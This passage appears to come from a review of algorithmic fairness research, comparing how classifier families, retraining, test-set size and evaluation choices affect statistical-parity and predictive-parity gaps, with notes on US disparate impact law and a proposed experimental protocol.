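| Reoffending, white and Black (Joshi) | Not stated | Statistical parity | 0.02 | Not tested | 0.06 | Discriminant analysis 0.05, gradient boosting 0.05 |
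| | | Predictive parity | 0.05 | Not tested | 0.01 | Discriminant analysis 0.03, gradient boosting 0.01 |
| Adult, men and women (Pham and colleagues) | Not stated | Statistical parity | 0.17 | Chart only | At most 0.10 | None |
| Seven data sets, 15 comparisons (Pham and colleagues) | Not stated | Statistical parity, average size | 0.15 | Smallest | In between | None |
| Five data sets, eight comparisons (Shome and colleagues) | Not stated | Statistical parity | Chart only | Smaller in several cases | Smaller in several cases | AdaBoost, chart only |

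No classifier family has the smallest statistical-parity gap in every comparison. Logistic regression has a larger gap than the forest in *FAIREDU* and between racial groups in the parole data, but a smaller one in the reoffending data and between the sexes in the parole data.

The classifiers rank in nearly opposite orders on the two fairness gaps for race, in both the parole and reoffending data. For sex, the four classifiers rank in the same order on both gaps, from logistic regression with the smallest to the support vector machine with the largest.

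The sign of the predictive-parity gap partly explains why these results seem to conflict. When a classifier widens the selection gap by accepting more doubtful cases from the advantaged group, precision in that group usually falls. When it does so by accepting fewer doubtful cases from the disadvantaged group, precision in that group usually rises. Either change lowers the predictive-parity gap. In the comparisons by race, most of the gaps were positive, so lowering them brought them closer to zero. In the comparison by sex, logistic regression's gap was already about zero, and the other models' gaps were further below zero.

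Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that lenders should compare classifier families early on, which takes few resources and can complement or replace tuning a single family. They note that models with similar performance can differ in fairness, and they draw on the legal idea that a company should prefer the less discriminatory of two comparable models. They apply Lee and Floridi's approach to mortgage data from 2021.

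The parole results support the premise, since accuracy varied by half a percentage point across classifiers while the largest selection gap between women and men was nearly twice the smallest. They also show that such a search may not find one model that is best on every fairness measure. By race, the forest and the tree had the smallest selection gaps, while logistic regression and the support vector machine had the smallest precision gaps. Samad and colleagues warn that fairness measures alone are not enough to choose a model, and recommend weighing them against accuracy and the circumstances of the decision.

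## Differences between classifiers compared with retraining and tuning

Samad and colleagues want lenders to compare classifier families, but a lender that trains the same logistic regression on two random subsets of its records also gets two different statistical-parity gaps. If retraining within one family changes the gap as much as switching families does, then the differences found by comparing one model per family are mostly due to chance.

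### Thousands of models from each family

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, repeatedly retrained three classifier families on the Adult data, Alabama employment records from the Folktables collection, and New York mortgage applications from 2017. From each data set they drew 3,000 records, split them at random into training and test records 5,000 times, and trained a model from each family on every split. They did this for 45 different draws, for a total of 225,000 models per family and data set. They measured each model's gap between white and non-white people on the full data set, so the choice of test records adds almost no error to the figures.

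The table gives the average statistical-parity gap, with its standard deviation across models in parentheses, and the average accuracy.

| Data | Measure | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gap | 0.098 (0.010) | 0.060 (0.013) | 0.109 (0.013) |
| | Accuracy | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.821 |
| Folktables | Gap | 0.073 (0.015) | 0.032 (0.014) | 0.063 (0.013) |
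| | Accuracy | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| New York mortgages | Gap | 0.300 (0.021) | 0.192 (0.052) | 0.194 (0.013) |
| | Accuracy | 0.734 | 0.748 | 0.780 |

The difference between forests and logistic regression is too large for retraining to explain. If the gaps are normally distributed, a randomly chosen forest has a larger gap than a randomly chosen logistic regression only about 1% of the time on Adult, 2% on Folktables and 3% on the mortgage data. Logistic regression and boosted trees are harder to distinguish on Adult and Folktables. Boosted trees have the larger average gap on Adult, but the order reverses in about one pair in four. Logistic regression has the larger average gap on Folktables, but the order reverses in almost one pair in three. On the mortgage data, the order hardly ever reverses.

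With the three classifier families pooled, differences between their average gaps account for about 75% of the variance in the gap on Adult, 61% on Folktables and 70% on the mortgage data. Retraining accounts for the rest.

These percentages overstate the effect of the classifier family, because the forests were unusually small. Hays and colleagues limited them to ten trees, each at most five splits deep, and left the other two families at their default settings. A forest this restricted may select few people, as the forest in *FAIREDU* did, and that alone would keep its gap small. Hays and colleagues don't report selection rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the forests' advantage comes from voting among trees and how much from their small size.

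A firm that wants a small gap can train many models and keep the one with the smallest. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the smallest of ten lies about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the smallest of 60 about 2.3. Choosing the best of ten logistic regressions on Adult would therefore reduce the gap from 0.098 to about 0.083, and choosing the best of 60 would reduce it to about 0.075, still above the forests' average. The mortgage forests vary much more, so the best of ten would have a gap of about 0.11 instead of 0.19. That improvement is about three quarters as large as the one from replacing an average logistic regression with an average forest. A firm with one fixed data set would gain less than this from retraining, because part of the spread comes from the 45 different draws of the data.

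Accuracy is a poor indicator of these differences. Hays and colleagues report that the largest and smallest gaps within a family often differed by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually differed by less than five.

They also tried Fairlearn, a software package that can train a model under a fairness constraint, and set the limit on the selection gap at 0.2. On the mortgage data, the constraint reduced logistic regression's average gap from 0.300 to 0.241 and hardly changed its accuracy. Ordinary boosted trees had a smaller gap (0.194) and higher accuracy (0.780). Changing the classifier family therefore helped more than this constraint, though a stricter limit might have reversed that.

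### Error from the test records

A firm can't measure its gap on a full population. It has a test set, and in a small one the error can be larger than any difference between families. The smaller of the two planted-bias datasets, for example, left about 70 members of the disadvantaged group for testing. If a classifier selects 15% of them, the standard error of that rate is:

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 70) = 0.043

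If the classifier also selects 30% of 200 people in the other group, that rate has a standard error of 0.032. Combined with the first group's standard error of 0.043, this gives the gap a standard error of √(0.043² + 0.032²), or about 0.054. A measured gap of 0.15 is then compatible with true gaps from roughly 0.05 to 0.25.

The predictive-parity gap is estimated less precisely because it is calculated only from the people selected. If 15 per cent of a group of 70 are selected, that is ten or eleven people. With a precision of 0.70, the standard error for that group alone is about 0.14.

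Comparing two classifiers on the same test records is more precise than these figures suggest, because the people whom both select or both reject cancel out. Suppose the first classifier selects four of the 70 whom the second rejects, and the second selects one whom the first rejects. The two selection rates differ by 3/70, or 0.043, and the standard error of that difference is:

√(4 + 1 − 3²/70) / 70 = 0.032

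Two separate samples of 70 would give a standard error of about 0.060. The difference is still well within the range of chance. With 7,000 people and the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.003 and the result would be clear.

A firm that trains many models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap will also overestimate the improvement because of measurement error. Suppose 60 models have true gaps with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the test sets add independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.04. The chosen model's measured gap will be about 0.10 below the average. Its true gap will, on average, be only about 0.006 below, so nearly all of the apparent improvement will disappear when the firm tests the model on new people.

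### Stable averages and unstable decisions

A family's gap can stay almost the same from one training run to the next while the people it selects change. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* measures this with self-consistency, the probability that two models of the same kind, trained on different resamples of the records, make the same decision about a person. If B₁ out of B models select the person and B₀ reject them:

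self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

With 101 models, a split of 51 to 50 gives a score of 0.495, about the same as tossing a coin, and full agreement gives 1. At least 87 models must agree to reach 0.75.

The researchers trained 101 logistic regressions, 101 single decision trees and 101 random forests on each of several splits of the data, with a threshold of 0.5 and without the group attribute. On COMPAS, self-consistency was below 0.75 for 22% to 23% of people with logistic regression, 54% with forests and 62% to 64% with trees. On New York mortgages, it was below 0.75 for 2% with logistic regression, 29% to 36% with forests and 41% to 47% with trees. Instability can also differ between groups. With trees on the Adult data, 38% of men and 18% of women had a self-consistency below 0.75.

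The experiment leaves out nearest neighbours, but the earlier example with uninformative features suggests how they would compare. With k = 1, two classifiers trained on fresh records give the same prediction for a member of group A with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and for a member of group B with probability 0.58. With k = 15, these probabilities rise to about 0.67 and 0.90. Logistic regression trained on enough records would always give the same prediction, yet it had the largest gap, so a classifier can be stable under retraining and still treat the groups very unequally.

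The paper's appendix gives selection rates and error shares for each group, so both fairness gaps can be calculated. In the table below, the first column of numbers is the base-rate gap in the records. On COMPAS, a prediction that someone will not reoffend counts as favourable. "New Adult" is a newer set of census records, here for California.

| Data and groups | Recorded | Parity gap, logistic | Parity gap, tree | Parity gap, forest | Precision gap, logistic | Precision gap, tree | Precision gap, forest |
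|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 0.20 | 0.183 | 0.203 | 0.200 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| COMPAS, white and non-white | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.130 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| New Adult income, white and non-white | 0.09 | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.084 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| New Adult income, men and women | 0.12 | 0.027 | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| New Adult employment, men and women | 0.07 | −0.043 | −0.005 | −0.003 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
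| New York mortgages, white and non-white | 0.08 | 0.115 | 0.062 | 0.079 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Texas mortgages, non-Hispanic and Hispanic | 0.09 | 0.133 | 0.074 | 0.087 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

These are averages over hundreds of models, so they are much better evidence than one model per family. The single trees largely fit the theory of label copying. Their statistical-parity gap matches the recorded gap on Adult and COMPAS and is smaller in the other rows. A tree without the group attribute will often copy labels from the wrong group, which brings the two selection rates closer together. Logistic regression has a larger statistical-parity gap than the recorded one on COMPAS and both mortgage datasets, where its precision gap is smaller than the tree's. The accounting identity allows this kind of trade-off.

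The two rows for New Adult income come from the same people and features. Logistic regression has the largest gap by race and the smallest by sex. In the employment data it selects more women than men, although fewer women in the records have jobs. A firm that picked a classifier family for its small gap on one attribute could therefore end up with a large gap on another.

To remove the variance, the researchers also replaced each model with an ensemble of 15 to 51 models of the same kind that vote on each decision. They trained 101 ensembles and made no decision about people on whom the ensembles disagreed too often. If single trees have small gaps because their decisions are partly random, voting should widen those gaps and make them more similar to those of the other model families.

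The gaps for trees and logistic regression moved closer together on COMPAS and the New York mortgages. On COMPAS, the trees' gap rose from 0.101 to 0.158 and logistic regression's only from 0.145 to 0.156, so the difference between them fell from 0.044 to 0.002. On the mortgages, the trees' gap rose from 0.062 to 0.091 while logistic regression's stayed at 0.115, so the difference fell from 0.053 to 0.024. On New Adult income by sex, the two moved further apart, because the trees' gap rose from 0.075 to 0.097 while logistic regression's stayed at about 0.03. Variance explains a good part of the differences between the classifiers in the gaps by race, but apparently none of the difference in the gap by sex.

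The figures after voting exclude people who received no decision, about 4% of the COMPAS test records for logistic regression and 12% to 15% for trees. Excluding them may account for some of the change.

The paper concludes that most benchmark data sets are close to fair when fairness is measured by error rates and researchers account for variance. On COMPAS, however, the statistical-parity gaps after voting were 0.16 to 0.19.

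In the mortgage results, two studies' gaps for logistic regression differ more than the gaps for different classifier families do within either study. For New York mortgages from 2017, *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* reports a gap of 0.115 between white and non-white applicants, and Hays and colleagues report 0.300. The first study's models were right for 80% of non-white and 83% of white applicants, and the second study's models were right for 73% of all applicants. Hays and colleagues used the first study's cleaned data, but they trained on part of 3,000 records instead of most of 244,107 and may have used different features or settings.

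### The same threshold or the same number selected

On the Adult data, the single trees have a slightly larger statistical-parity gap than logistic regression (0.203 against 0.183), but they also select more people. At a threshold of 0.5, logistic regression selects about 20% of people, the forest 23% and the tree about 26%.

Odds help separate the effect of the classifier family from the effect of its overall selection rate. Logistic regression selects 26.5% of men and 8.2% of women, so the odds of selection are 0.265/0.735 = 0.36 for men and 0.082/0.918 = 0.09 for women, a ratio of 4.0. The ratio is 3.9 for the forest and 3.5 for the tree. Moving the cut-off changes the selection rates a lot but often leaves this ratio about the same. If the ratios hold here and each family selects 23% of everyone, the gap would be 0.20 for logistic regression and the forest and 0.19 for the tree, so the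 tree would go from having the largest gap to having the smallest.

In the New York mortgage data, the number of applicants selected makes less difference. White applicants' odds of selection are 2.0 times those of non-white applicants with logistic regression, 1.5 times with the forest and 1.4 times with the tree. On COMPAS, the corresponding ratios are 1.9, 1.7 and 1.5. Matching the selection rates would probably not change the order of the classifier families on either dataset.

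A tree with pure leaves gives everyone it selects the same score. To cut the share of people selected from 26% to 23%, the firm would therefore have to reject some of them at random. This would lower both groups' selection rates by the same proportion and bring the gap on the Adult dataset to about 0.18.

The right comparison depends on how the classifier will be used. A bank that approves every applicant who meets a fixed risk cutoff needs the results at a common threshold, while an employer with 130 vacancies needs the results when each classifier selects the same number of applicants.

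### Model choice among eight other decisions

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, compared the choice of family with other decisions that analysts make, often without much thought. Their task was to predict from US census records whether a person on a low income has public health insurance. They varied nine decisions:

- the family (logistic regression, random forest, gradient boosting or elastic net, a linear model with two penalties on its weights);
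- whether to leave out race, sex or both;
- which small racial groups to drop from the training records;
- whether to rescale the numeric features;
- how to group ages;
- how to group incomes;
- how to encode categories as numbers;
- whether to balance the training and test sets by label, race or both;
- the cut-off, either 0.5 or a fixed share of people.

The combinations produce 61,440 models in total. Across these models, the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gap in true-positive rates and the gap in false-positive rates, ranged from 0 to 1, the full possible range. It was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19).

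When the variance of this measure was divided among the nine decisions and their combinations, the way of splitting the records accounted for 37.5%, the split combined with the cut-off for 31.3%, and the cut-off alone for 8.1%. The classifier family appears among the ten largest effects only in combination with other decisions, such as the grouping of incomes, and each of those combinations accounts for less than 1%.

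This result is compatible with the 61% to 75% that follows from Hays and colleagues' figures, although it looks like the opposite, because a share of variance depends on what else varies. Hays and colleagues changed only the classifier family and the training records, while Simson and colleagues changed eight other things. Simson and colleagues also left every family at its default settings, so their study doesn't test tuning.

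Their measure also exaggerates the importance of the split. It takes the largest difference between any two of nine racial groups, and the smallest group makes up 0.01% of the records. In a data set of 140,000 people, roughly the size of the Californian version of this task, that is 14 people, and only some of them are in the test set. A single prediction can then move a group's true-positive rate from 0 to 1. The split determines which of these few people are tested, which probably explains much of the 37.5%.

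A second experiment supports this reading. Simson and colleagues evaluated each model in 28 ways, for example with all minorities combined into one group, or only with people from Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores for the same predictions differed by at least 0.9. One random forest scored 0.638 under the original evaluation and 0, the best possible score, under another. They call deliberately choosing an evaluation to get a favorable score "fairness hacking". Comparisons of classifier families are open to the same abuse unless the analyst fixes the groups and the test set before seeing any results.

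### When a firm can stop searching

American discrimination law gives firms a practical reason to ask how much the gap varies between models. In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) describe the three steps of a disparate impact case under the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. First, the plaintiff shows that a neutral practice leads to worse outcomes for a protected group. The lender then gives a business justification. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same business interest. A classifier with the same accuracy and a smaller selection gap is an obvious candidate for that alternative.

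The law is less clear about how hard a firm must look for an alternative. Hays and colleagues note that the US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but wrote in 2023 that some extra cost does not rule out an alternative. An executive order of April 2025 also denounced disparate impact liability itself. Gillis and colleagues thought that abolishing it would probably take an act of Congress for housing, and at least new regulations for other credit.

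Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop. The expected gain from training one more model is the chance that it beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The improvement can't exceed the best gap so far, since the gap can't fall below zero (they count only gaps against the protected group). For the chance, they prove an upper limit that holds after every number of models t at once, with probability 1 − α:

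1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

With α at 0.05, the limit is 0.44 after ten models, 0.11 after 60 and 0.07 after 100. If the best gap so far is 0.08, one more model will reduce it by at most 0.035, 0.009 and 0.006 on average, respectively. The firm stops when this maximum average reduction is smaller than the improvement that would justify the cost of training. The limit is conservative because, if all models come from the same distribution, the chance that the 61st is the best so far is 1/61, or 0.016, compared with the limit of 0.11.

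In their experiments, the true gain from another model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and much sooner in several cases. Training roughly four million small models cost about $165. The guarantee failed more often than it should have when they measured gaps on small test sets. The true gain should exceed the limit in at most 5% of searches, but it did so in 16% for logistic regression on Folktables and 38% for forests. They attribute this to the artificial way they built the test.

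The rule applies to any fixed random procedure, including one that randomly picks a classifier family and then its settings. A firm that retrains only logistic regressions can show that training more of them would hardly help, but it can't rule out that a boosted tree would. On the New York mortgage data, boosted trees were more accurate and had smaller gaps between groups.

### A protocol for isolating the classifier family

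None of these studies changes only the classifier family, and none includes nearest neighbours. An experiment that did both would need the following steps.

1. Start with a large data set whose labels the researcher is willing to treat as true. Plant label bias, under-representation or both in the training records only, at several known strengths.
2. Make the test set large enough. With a precision of 0.70 in both groups, a standard error of 0.02 for the predictive-parity gap takes about 1,050 selected people per group. At a selection rate of 0.15, that means 7,000 members of the disadvantaged group.
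3. Fix the features, their scaling, the two groups and the measures in advance. Run everything both with and without the group attribute.
4. Draw about 50 training samples that don't overlap, and train every family on each of them. Differences between families on the same sample are then free of much of the luck of the draw. For two families as variable as logistic regression and boosted trees on Adult, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.002, enough to detect the 0.011 between them.
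5. Train each family over its whole range of settings, from k = 1 to several hundred neighbours, from three leaves to fully grown trees, and from no penalty to a strong one. Compare the families at their most accurate settings and also at settings with equal accuracy. This separates the family from the strength of its regularisation.
6. Report both gaps at a threshold of 0.5 and with the same number of people selected, breaking ties at random, together with each group's selection rate and precision.
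7. Divide the variance of each gap among the family, the settings within it, the training sample and the random seed.

A difference that remains after accounting for retraining and tuning is due to the classifier family, but it could still have several causes. To separate them, researchers can repeat the comparison, changing one assumption at a time. They can add products of features to logistic regression, replace its threshold with random selection, use one randomly chosen neighbour instead of a vote in k-nearest neighbours, or replace a single decision tree with many trees that vote.
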